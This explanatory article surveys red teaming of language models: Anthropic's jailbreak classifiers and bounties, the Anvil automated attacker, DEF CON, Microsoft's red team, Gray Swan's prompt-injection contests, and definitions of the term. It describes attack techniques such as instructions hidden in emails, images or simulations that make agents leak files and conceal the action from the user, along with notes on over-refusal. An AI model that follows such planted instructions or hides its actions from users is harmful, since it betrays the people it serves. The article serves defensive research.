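The third step supplies the attacks for adversarial training. The attacker in this step only follows instructions, whereas MART and GPT-Red trained their attackers. When a new danger comes to light, the developers can change the rules and generate new data.

One classifier checks the user's input and the other checks the model's output. The output classifier checks only the reply, so the input classifier also learns to block messages that set up a code for the reply, or otherwise ask for a reply that makes no sense without the question.

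A chatbot displays its reply as it writes, so the output classifier has to judge the reply after every token. Let $y$ be 1 if a complete reply of $T$ tokens is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let $p_k$ be the classifier's estimate, after $k$ tokens, of the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. Training minimises

$$\lambda\,L_{\text{next}}+\sum_{k=1}^{T}L_{\text{BCE}}(y,\,p_k)$$

The loss $L_{\text{BCE}}$ (binary cross-entropy) is large when the classifier is confident and wrong. The researchers add $L_{\text{next}}$, the ordinary next-token prediction loss, with weight $\lambda$ as regularisation. The sum trains the classifier to recognise a harmful reply as early as possible. In use, the system stops the reply once the estimate passes a threshold.

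The researchers found that the classifier performed better when $p_k$ was the highest score so far instead of the latest one. This matches how the filter works, since once it stops a reply, harmless text that would have followed cannot restart it.

### The first bounty

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for finding faults). They invited 405 people, some of them experienced red teamers, to try to get answers to ten dangerous questions. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on how many questions a participant got answered.

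No participant got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model's. When the researchers required a similar level of detail, no participant got more than six. Participants still extracted some harmful information, so the filter was far from reliable on individual questions.

The paper reports over 3,000 hours of effort, a cautious estimate based on usage logs and the participants' own reports. The researchers' average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

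One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error in the software around the classifier. The error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, and an attacker could still have used the leaked text.

The researchers had put robustness first, so the prototype refused far too many legitimate requests to be a product. They then trained a second set of classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a new constitution about chemical weapons. With these classifiers, the system refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. Refusals on real Claude traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7% more computation.

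These results come from different systems. The prototype had withstood thousands of hours of human attack but was impractical. The paper used only automated tests on the practical version.

### The public challenge of February 2025

The following month, Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration system with classifiers for chemical weapons. Participants had to get answers to eight questions, and an automatic grader showed them a score for each answer. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chat interactions, and this time four teams succeeded, earning $55,000 between them. One team answered all eight questions with a universal jailbreak, another used a borderline universal jailbreak, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks.

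Anthropic reports that 339 people got past the first question, so more may have tried. Each of the four winners needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even after getting the first seven answers, no one got the eighth in under three hours of active work. On the sixth question, participants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. A real attacker would have no grader and might not notice that an answer was wrong.

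Anthropic also argues that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. Across the eight questions, answers from successful jailbreaks averaged about 4.8 points for relevant detail, compared with 7.0 for a helpful-only model. But Anthropic accepts that much of this gap is probably due to participants moving on as soon as they had a passing score. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the helpful-only ones. The scores therefore don't show how much detail a patient attacker could have obtained.

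### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, January 2026) presented a replacement that works in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that takes Claude's activations as input. Claude computes these anyway while writing its reply, so the probe adds little computation. The few exchanges it flags as suspicious go to a more powerful classifier.

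This second classifier reads both sides of the conversation. The old output classifier could miss a reply that was dangerous only as an answer to a particular question. Anthropic reports that the new system adds only about 1% to the computation required and had the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach the company had tested.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the refusal rate on real traffic was 0.05% and that nobody found a universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours of red teaming.

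### How much a failed search proves

When testers find no universal jailbreak, this shows that one is hard to find, for those people and in that amount of time. Suppose that testers come across universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of one every $H$ hours. The chance of finding none in $t$ hours is then

$$e^{-t/H}$$

If 3,000 hours of testing pass without a find, we can be 95% confident only that $H$ is more than about 1,000 hours. After 1,700 hours without a find, that lower bound is about 570 hours. The successor's shorter test therefore supports a weaker claim, though the successor may well be the stronger system. Once a company releases a model, thousands of people can attack it for months, and they need to succeed only once if they publish what they find.

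In practice the rate varies, because skilled attackers learn from each attempt and a small number of them may account for most of the successes. A test in which a hundred people each give up after an afternoon gives a developer little information about what one expert could do in a month.

A filter that blocks every universal jailbreak can still let through a few dangerous answers. Anthropic says its protection is weaker against people who need only a little help, or who take a route to a weapon that the company has not focused on. Sharma and colleagues found that some questions were much easier to jailbreak than others, so a test's result depends on which questions the testers choose.

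Universality is also a matter of degree. Anthropic pointed out in 2026 that developers and governments have no agreed scale for how severe a jailbreak is. It proposed one for discussion, alongside a HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5.

### Turning reported jailbreaks into training data

Anthropic's safeguards report of May 2025 describes what happens after someone bypasses the classifiers. It explains how the company meets AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the protections it requires for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

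By then, Anthropic had a new version of the classifiers almost ready for release. To test it, Anthropic replayed attacks from the first bounty that had obtained at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer. The earlier system, which had withstood thousands of hours of attack, blocked 93.1% of them, and the new version blocked 98.3%, reducing failures by a factor of about four. The new version also blocked 99.7% of 10,000 examples that combined 25 biology questions with known jailbreak techniques. All of these were old attacks. Anthropic also warned that the classifiers it deploys might be easier to break than the ones in the public challenge, because they are smaller and have to raise fewer false alarms.

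Anthropic handles new jailbreaks with a procedure called rapid response. A language model writes many variations on a reported jailbreak, and the developers train a new classifier on them. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from the first bounty, split by date into two halves. After the developers trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half, the success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

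Splitting the prompts by date makes this a fairer test than splitting them at random, because the classifier has to handle attacks that people wrote later. But those people were attacking the old system, so they could not adapt to the new classifier.

Training the new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes an hour or two, although deploying it can take days. Training this quickly raised the false alarm rate from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of difficult but harmless biology questions. Anthropic thought that training on more harmless examples of advanced biology would probably correct this. Some attacks will expose flaws in the design of the defence, which Anthropic expects to take weeks or months to fix.

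Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on 10 to 20% of days, or fewer. At 20%, anyone who could search the internet could get past the filter on 73 days a year. Whereas Redwood had aimed for a classifier that never failed, Anthropic aims to make failures rare and short, so that nobody can rely on the model through a project lasting months.

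This depends on Anthropic learning about jailbreaks quickly. It monitors conversations with slower, more powerful classifiers, pays other companies to watch public forums and black markets, and runs a standing bounty that pays between $1,500 and $26,000. The top reward works out to $520 an hour for someone who needs 50 hours, as winners of the public challenge did. Anthropic said it would monitor the market for jailbreaks, because people who could sell them for more elsewhere would have less reason to report them.

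Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, each examined several versions of the classifiers before release, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic says their findings helped it strengthen the defences. Both bodies and FAR AI also attacked versions of the 2026 successor.

### Anvil

By 2026, the classifiers had become so robust that human testers were slow to find faults in them. In one bounty on the biology classifiers, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a serious jailbreak for only one of eight questions, and weaker ones for three more. This matters because a developer may have only hours or days to test a model before releasing it, while attackers have months afterwards.

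Anthropic therefore built an automated attacker, which it presented in November 2026 under the name Anvil. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (Zhidongxi) describes it in detail in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). Anvil starts many independent Claude sessions, which attack the target model and its classifiers in parallel. Researchers can suggest starting strategies. Each session reads the target's reply, revises its approach and tries again, over many turns. Anvil also has tools for probing the classifier's scores, which Anthropic's previous automated system lacked. With similar resources, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while the older system completed 75.

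Anthropic had already reported the main comparison between the system and people in an October update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It ran the system on the eight questions from its biology bounties of April to September 2026, against three generations of classifiers. In 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier generation, the system found a more severe jailbreak than the best human submission, and in the other it found an equally severe one. This took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

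People still found attack strategies that Anvil missed. Claude sorted samples of both sides' attacks into 54 strategies, of which 30 were common to both, 18 came only from people and 6 came only from Anvil, so a developer who replaced the bounty with Anvil would have lost a third of them. Anvil used most of the shared strategies more effectively than people did, and the strategies that only Anvil found scored higher than those that only people found.

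Anvil also found three universal jailbreaks, which were more severe than the best two candidates people had submitted. Here "universal" means that one template works on several questions with small changes, which is a looser standard than Sharma and colleagues had set.

In a cybersecurity test, outside experts tried 22 combinations of task and model and reported 11 successes. Anthropic rejected nine of these because the experts had used a second, less protected model to write or run some of the code. Anvil succeeded on all 24 combinations within three and a half hours, without such help. Anthropic's rule makes sense for measuring the safeguards on one model, but a criminal has no reason to follow it. The safeguards did increase the number of messages Anvil needed for most tasks, from between 100 and 1,000 to between 1,000 and 10,000.

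### Using Anvil to improve the defence

*Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes Anvil as a system that both searches for jailbreaks and designs better safeguards. According to 智东西, Anvil contributes to safeguard design by helping researchers compare versions of a classifier to see which is harder to break.

The best-documented case is a classifier that stops users from extracting Claude's hidden reasoning. The researchers assembled 79 test sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Anvil can use these sessions to rank versions of the classifier in about three hours instead of a day. The table compares early and later versions. The third and fourth rows show how many requests Anvil needed before half of its sessions had extracted a substantial amount of reasoning.

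| Measure | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that the classifier missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Requests Anvil needed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests Anvil needed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The classifier seems to have improved almost eightyfold on fixed attacks, but an attacker that adapts needed only three to three and a half times as many requests. The result for adaptive attacks is the better guide to what a determined person would face. The figures for real traffic also improved, but Anthropic introduced other protections at the same time and does not credit Anvil with the whole change.

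Skye and Eam also tried to automate the design of a remedy, but for a model instead of a filter. They gave an OpenAI model, GPT 6.1 Sol, twelve hours to restore safe behaviour to a small open model whose refusals had been removed. It wrote training examples, retrained the model and used the test scores to plan its next attempt. On questions it could not test against, harmful answers fell from 470 of 663 judgments to 1. Refusals of harmless questions rose from none to 25 of 348, about 7%, exceeding the researchers' limit of five percentage points. Both sets of questions came from the same two public collections, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar requests.

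Anvil's strength depends on the Claude model that runs it, and more capable models usually break more defences. Anvil also needs a version of Claude without the usual safeguards. When Anthropic switched on the safeguards for the attacker, they blocked up to 97% of its sessions, 85% of them at the first request. Outsiders would find it hard to repeat these tests, or run similar attacks, with the Claude that Anthropic sells. They could still try another company's model, or an open one that has no such filter.

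## Red-teaming exercises on deployed systems and how they differ

Anthropic paid people to attack its classifiers and then trained new classifiers on what they found, but many red-teaming exercises involve no training. Attackers spend a limited time trying to make a finished product fail, then report the failures to the people who maintain it. The maintainers may respond by updating the software or withdrawing a permission, and may leave the language model unchanged.

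### From scope to retest

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six early exercises and found no agreed way of running one. They drew up a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after the attack. An exercise that answers them goes roughly like this:

1. The organisers set the scope. They decide which version of the product to test, which of its safeguards to leave on, and what kinds of failure they want to find.
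2. They write the rules, which say how long the attackers have, what they can see and change, and which tools they may use. The closer these limits are to a real attacker's, the more the result means.
3. They choose the attackers, who may be specialists, members of the public or language models. In the six exercises, members of the public had about 30 to 50 minutes for a task, while two companies went on testing for six or seven months before release.
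4. Judges score the attempts, deciding which ones count as failures and how serious each failure is.
5. The attackers report what they did in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, and the organisers decide who may read the report.
6. The people responsible for the product make a change, and someone repeats the attack, with variations, to see whether the change worked.

### The public exercise at DEF CON

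In August 2023, eight AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, let visitors to the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas attack their language models. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for the White House science office, called it the first public event of its kind. The exercise lasted two and a half days and covered 21 topics, from cybersecurity to misinformation, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*.

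The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, list 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages, or about eight conversations per person and nine messages per conversation. Participants chose challenges from a board like the one on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. KQED reported that getting a model to defame a celebrity earned 20 points and getting it to show bias against a group of people earned 50.

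A scoring system like this affects what people find. Feffer and colleagues observed that attackers with little time tend to stay with subjects where they succeed quickly, so a risk that takes hours to explore may go untested. The exercise was better at showing how many ways ordinary people could make the models misbehave. *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (Crouse, 2023) reports that the results went to the White House and the Congressional AI Caucus because the organisers wanted to inform policy as well as the companies.

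In a later DEF CON challenge, participants had to show a major flaw that the model card, the developer's published description of the model, did not mention. *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, by a participant from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, explains that one successful jailbreak was no longer the aim.

### Microsoft's hundred products

Microsoft's AI Red Team, formed in 2018, tests the company's own products. By October 2024 it had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) sets out the team's scheme for describing a failure, which covers the system under test, the person the testers are imitating, the techniques they used, the weakness that let the attack through, and the impact on the victim.

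Testers can imitate ordinary users as well as attackers. In one operation, they played chatbot users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one. In another, they repeatedly asked an image generator for pictures of a secretary and a boss without specifying either person's gender, and labelled the results by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a harmful reply to an innocent user is probably worse than the same reply to someone who worked hard to get it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker.

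When the testers imitate attackers, they seldom need methods as elaborate as the gradient-based ones that university groups train against. One model that refused illegal requests in text often complied when the testers put the same instructions in a picture. In another operation, they combined simple steps. They used prompts in a less common language to learn which internal functions an application had, planted an instruction that made the application write a program calling those functions, and ran the program to extract private data. Training the model to resist one of these steps might not have stopped the others.

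Some failures have nothing to do with the model. A video-processing service used an outdated component that let an attacker gain access to the company's internal network by uploading a malicious file. The service's developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. Adversarial training would not have found or fixed this flaw.

Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. This separation lets the testers move on to another product, but a finding does no good unless a different group acts on it.

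### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan, a company that has also tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, runs public red-teaming contests with cash prizes. In its first, held in September and October 2024, 631 participants made 100,000 attempts to jailbreak 25 models for a share of $40,000. The company's chief executive told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours to break, but that skilled contestants usually succeeded within about a day. A 2025 contest on AI agents also set aside $10,000 for people who found legitimate requests that the models wrongly refused, according to Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming*.

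*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented contest, the indirect prompt injection arena of late 2025. The researchers built 41 scenarios in which an agent is partway through a task, such as triaging email or reviewing code. The contestant filled in one marked place in an email, file or web page. An attack had to make the agent carry out a specific harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep it from mentioning this in its final message to the user. A program checked the action, and a second judge scored the message from 0 to 10 on each criterion. A pass required more than 7 on every criterion.

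The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Every model failed at least once. Attempts succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%).

Contestants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest, or 35%, although only 0.5% of their attempts succeeded. They made about 12,000 attempts on it, averaging about 320 per scenario, and a single success counted as breaking the scenario. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

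Successes against each model accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the contest, so the attackers, unlike the one in MART, were not running out of attacks that worked. This may be partly because they reused earlier successes. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, and one family of nearly identical attacks, in which attackers told the agent it was inside a simulation, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

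Dziemian and colleagues also took a selection of successful attacks and tried them on all the models. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time, while no attack that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A few successful attacks on a robust model may therefore be more useful to a developer as training data than many on a weak one.

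The contestants knew more than most real attackers would, because they could read the conversation so far and knew which action to aim for. But they could plant only one message and could not build on the agent's reply. The organisers therefore present their success rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning switched off.

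Gray Swan has repeated the arena several times with new scenarios. In October 2026, it relaunched its contest platform with the IPI Black challenge, which offered $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the targets as agents running in production software, which is closer to a deployed product than the simulated tasks of 2025. Contestants may use their own AI agents, but a person must direct each one, and anyone who lets an agent run out of control faces a ban.

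The work has also become harder. The top attacker on the original platform was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at persuading models to break their rules. Setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it.

### How exercises and training projects compare

| | Red-teaming exercise | Adversarial training project |
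|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find weaknesses so that someone can fix them | Make a model fail less often, including on attacks nobody has tried yet |
| Target | A product with its tools, filters and permissions | A model or classifier in training |
| Timing | Shortly before release or afterwards, for anything from an hour to several months | During development, over repeated rounds |
| Failures needed | One, if it is serious and others can reproduce it | Usually thousands, as varied as possible |
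| Measure of success | How serious and how new the findings are, and whether they are gone at the retest | Success rate of held-out attacks, together with over-refusal and ordinary performance |
| Who acts on a finding | The product's developers, who may change code, a filter or a permission | The researchers, who retrain the model |
| What a clean result means | These attackers found nothing within the scope and the time allowed | The model is robust to this attacker, or the attacker is too weak |

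The choice of target matters because the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a model used both for creative writing and for summarising patient records. Gray Swan's 2025 arena doesn't fully fit either column, because it tested models in imitation products and there was no product team to change permissions.

A red-teaming exercise limited to single messages gives little idea of how well a product would resist attacks over a longer conversation. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 commercial models both ways, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with single messages and 24.7% of the time over several turns. Amazon's Nova Micro was more vulnerable to single messages, which succeeded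 64.9% of the time, compared with 30.9% for attacks over several turns. The ranking of the models changed with the kind of test.

### One email, handled both ways

Suppose a company's assistant can read its users' email, open their files and send messages. An outsider sends a user an email with a hidden instruction to forward a contract to an outside address. When the user asks which messages need a reply today, the assistant reads the email and forwards the contract.

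In an exercise, the red team reproduces this attack on a test account. Because the assistant's responses vary, the testers send the email 20 times, and the assistant forwards the contract six times. Using Microsoft's scheme, the testers would name the outsider as the actor and the leaked contract as the impact in their report. They would also list two weaknesses: the model follows instructions in the text it reads, and the assistant can send files to strangers without anyone's approval.

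The developers fix the second weakness by requiring the user to confirm before the assistant can send a file outside the company. At the retest, the assistant again tries to forward the contract in several runs, and each time the software stops it and asks the user. The developers can close the finding within days, although the model is as easy to fool as before. A careful retest would also check whether the hidden instruction can get the contract out another way, for instance by having the assistant paste the contract's text into a reply.

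The developers could have put a filter in front of the assistant instead, but a filter that discards suspicious emails also discards information the user needs. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that an agent protected by one such filter, PromptGuard, finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks under one kind of attack. The retest should therefore include ordinary work as well as the attack.

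A training project would address the first weakness, using the original email only as a starting point. An attacker model would write thousands of variants with different wording, pretexts, files and hiding places, and the developers would keep those that work. They would retrain the assistant to answer the user's question and ignore the hidden instruction, then test it on held-out scenarios, such as a calendar entry that tells it to make a payment.

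Thousands of variants may amount to only a few different attacks. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm compared two automatic attackers on the same small model, Qwen3-4B, using 560 practice tasks. They retrained the model on each attacker's successes and then tested it with three attacks left out of the retraining.

| Attacker used for training | Practice tasks broken | Working attacks collected | Worst result on new attacks |
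|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 19 of 40 tasks hijacked |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 11 of 40 tasks hijacked |

The attacker that seemed much stronger produced the weaker defence. The test was small, and the researchers had chosen the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, but they saw the same pattern in three of the four setups. They attribute this to an attacker reusing a good trick once it finds one. Both attackers had a check to encourage variety, but it measured differences in wording, so an attacker could pass it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

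The researchers then built a system called PIPETTE, which sorts attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for using a new technique. It also trains the model to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. Standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models trained this way. Attackers that could revise their message around 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks.

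Retraining the model and requiring the user's permission work best together. Suppose that retraining reduces the success rate of hostile emails from 30% to 0.5%. An assistant that receives 1,000 of them will still try to send out about five files. If it also needs the user's permission, the user sees about five requests, and a file leaks only if the user approves one. Without the retraining, the user would see about 300, and people who see that many requests tend to start approving them without reading.

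### Where the line blurs

Attacks from an exercise are often reused for training or later tests. After the 2025 arena, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the successful attacks on its own models, and gave the full data to the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They published only 95 attacks, all against a Qwen model and none of which worked on a commercial model. Publishing the rest would have helped attackers and let developers train on the test. Microsoft ran a contest from December 2024 to February 2025 in which people attacked specific defences for an email assistant, and kept the data for later use, according to MSRC's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025).

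Repeated red-teaming exercises on one model can amount to adversarial training with human attackers. Microsoft made its Phi-3 models safer this way, in what Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train its models and to test other systems, including the vending-machine agent and a recreation of Gray Swan's arena.

OpenAI has also made testing a permanent part of running GPT-5.6. Before release, it spent over 700,000 processor hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running a thousand A100s for about a month. It committed to continuing automated attacks for as long as the models are in use. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, applies a fix and tests again. These steps are the same as in an ordinary red-teaming exercise, but the testing has no end date.

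Red-teaming a deployed product tests the whole system. Besides the model's own training, GPT-5.6 has fast classifiers that flag dangerous subjects and a slower model that reviews what they flag and can block the reply. A jailbreak has to get past all of these, and OpenAI can respond by changing any of them. It trains the main model separately from the classifiers so that they are less likely to share blind spots.

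OpenAI keeps some of the red teamers' prompts out of training and uses them, with other held-out prompts, to test how the model behaves without its filters. On the most severe biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol replied safely 94.3% of the time, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. On harmless biology questions, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided over-refusal 98.9% of the time, compared with 91.7% for GPT-5.5.

### Reassurance without proof

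Feffer and colleagues argue that when companies and governments present red teaming as an answer to every risk, it comes close to "security theater", which makes people feel safe without making them safer. All six exercises they studied found harmful behaviour, and none led a company to withhold its model. A company can reasonably release a model after fixing the problems, but these companies often did not say what they had changed or how well it had worked, and only three of the six exercises made examples of the harmful behaviour public. As a result, outsiders could not tell whether the problems were gone.

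The choice of testers adds to the difficulty, because a company's own staff may never recommend cancelling a release, while outside testers may recommend it but can't enforce it. Another concern is that researchers focus more on harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, than on harms that nearly everyone would reject, such as leaking private data. Of 104 research papers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 69 dealt only with the first kind and 19 only with the second.

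They don't want companies to stop red teaming, because in all six cases it seemed to reveal harmful behaviour that more systematic tests had missed. They want organisers to say what they tested, what they knowingly left out, what the exercise cost and who is responsible for fixing any problems found.

Microsoft's testers (Bullwinkel and colleagues) acknowledge this scepticism in their paper and reply that nobody should expect proof. Like Ehghaghi and colleagues, they aim to make attacks cost more than they are worth. They also point out that a benchmark can measure only harms that someone has already thought of. Their team once connected a language model to speech software to find out whether it could run a telephone scam from start to finish, which no existing benchmark tested.

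CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* similarly argues for contests, in which people adapt their attacks to the model they are testing, as criminals would.

These replies explain why red teaming is useful, but they don't answer the complaint about disclosure. Microsoft's paper describes five cases in detail and reports a remedy in only one. It gives no count of the weaknesses the team found in its hundred products, or of those the developers fixed.

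Public comparisons partly address the complaint. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a site that publishes results on 17 benchmarks, including one for indirect prompt injection. Across 15 attacks, the chance of hijacking a model ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest, which it needs because it also sells private testing to the companies it ranks. It developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model came last on prompt injection. A business can use these figures to choose a model, but they don't cover the permissions and filters the business will add, so it still has to test its own product.

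## How the projects are named and organised

Developers use "red teaming" both for a test that ends in a report and for a project that retrains a model. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the term to US military simulations in the 1960s, which were used to anticipate threats from the Soviet Union. CSET explains that red stood for the enemy in those exercises and blue for the home side. Security specialists later used the same colours for people who try to break into a building or network and people who defend it. AI developers borrowed "red teaming" from these specialists.

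### Two papers from 2022

Two papers did much to establish the term "red teaming" for language models, but they used it for different things. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one copy of DeepMind's model Gopher write questions to attack another copy, which answered as a chatbot. A smaller classifier, trained on attack conversations that Xu and colleagues had collected at Meta, flagged offensive answers. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive answers, or 3.7%.

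They then trained the attacker with reinforcement learning. Let $\phi$ be the attacker's parameters, $p_\phi$ the distribution of questions it writes, $p_t$ the chatbot's distribution of answers, and $r(x,y)$ the classifier's estimate that answer $y$ to question $x$ is offensive. The aim is

$$\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\phi,\;y\sim p_t(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

To keep the questions varied, the researchers penalised the attacker for drifting too far from its starting point. With the weakest penalty they tried, over 40% of the questions drew an offensive answer, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker had learned to ask the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible, which usually worked.

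This is the attacker's step in the min-max formula for adversarial training, without the developers' step. Training changes only $\phi$ and leaves the chatbot $p_t$ unchanged. Perez and colleagues suggested removing certain examples from the chatbot's training data, blocking certain phrases and rewriting its prompt. They left retraining to future work, including training the attacker and target together, which MART and GPT-Red later did.

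For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 crowd workers to attack Anthropic's chatbots, which had between 2.7 and 52 billion parameters. The workers made 38,961 attacks. At every turn, a worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model that scores how harmless a reply is. In one version of the chatbot, the chatbot wrote 16 replies and the preference model kept the two least harmful. Another version learned through reinforcement learning to write replies that score well.

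Workers attacked these versions too. The version that discarded replies was the hardest to break, though often because it was evasive. The version trained with reinforcement learning became harder to break as it got larger.

Ganguli and colleagues define red teaming as probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating the model to avoid them. Perez and colleagues probed a model but did not update it, so their work only partly fits this definition. Ganguli and colleagues still cite the Perez paper in support of the definition, alongside the 2019 project in which Dinan and colleagues retrained a classifier three times.

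### Official definitions

US government definitions describe red teaming as testing and leave out retraining. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" and added that testers often work with the developers under controlled conditions. AGORA, a policy database, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. NIST, the US standards institute, still uses the order's wording in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*.

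CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, disagrees with NIST about who may do the testing. Its *AI Red Teaming* describes red teaming as a safety and security evaluation by a third party. OpenAI's use of GPT-Red on its own models would therefore count as red teaming under NIST's definition but not under CISA's.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can meet their legal duties. It uses "red teaming" in two senses and doesn't define the term in its glossary. One sense is a way of evaluating a model, which CSET lists beside benchmarks and human uplift studies (tests of how much a model helps people with a task). The other, as ASIS International, an association of security professionals, points out, is testing whether outsiders can get into the developer's networks and premises. The code does avoid "threat modelling"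 because that term already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity, and uses "risk modelling" instead.

When developers combine testing with training, test data can end up in the training data. The code lists keeping it out as one way to show that an evaluation is sound.

CSET thinks AI developers have narrowed the term "red teaming" too far. Typing prompts into a chatbot is closer to stress-testing software than to simulating a break-in, and it leaves out attacks such as stealing the model or poisoning its training data. CSET also regards red teaming as one phase of testing, and warns regulators that a requirement to "red-team" a system will be open to interpretation until people agree on a definition.

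Practitioners add further conditions. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* draws on interviews with dozens of people who attack language models, from security professionals to artists. It describes red teaming as manual, collaborative and never malicious. That description fits a Gray Swan contestant much better than GPT-Red. NVIDIA's formal definition is broader and covers any systematic testing for vulnerabilities and risky behaviour. NVIDIA divides this testing into security red teaming, which includes attempts to steal data or disrupt a system, and content-based red teaming, which tries to make a model produce unwanted output. It advises people to say which kind they mean.

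### One project, several names

Redwood Research has used three names for its injury project. It announced the project in September 2021 as its "current project", wrote about "high-stakes reliability" in its 2022 paper, and wrote about a "robust injury classifier" in a retrospective later that year. The last name fits best because the team had dropped its plan to train a story-writing model that needed no filter.

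The word "adversarial" also confused some readers. The project allowed unrestricted adversarial examples, so contractors could write whole passages from scratch. One reader, used to machine-learning papers, spent a couple of hours on the paper and related posts before accepting that its adversarial examples were not small changes to an input. Another pointed out that the Alignment Forum's definition of the term uses a well-known picture of a panda that is misclassified after changes too slight to see.

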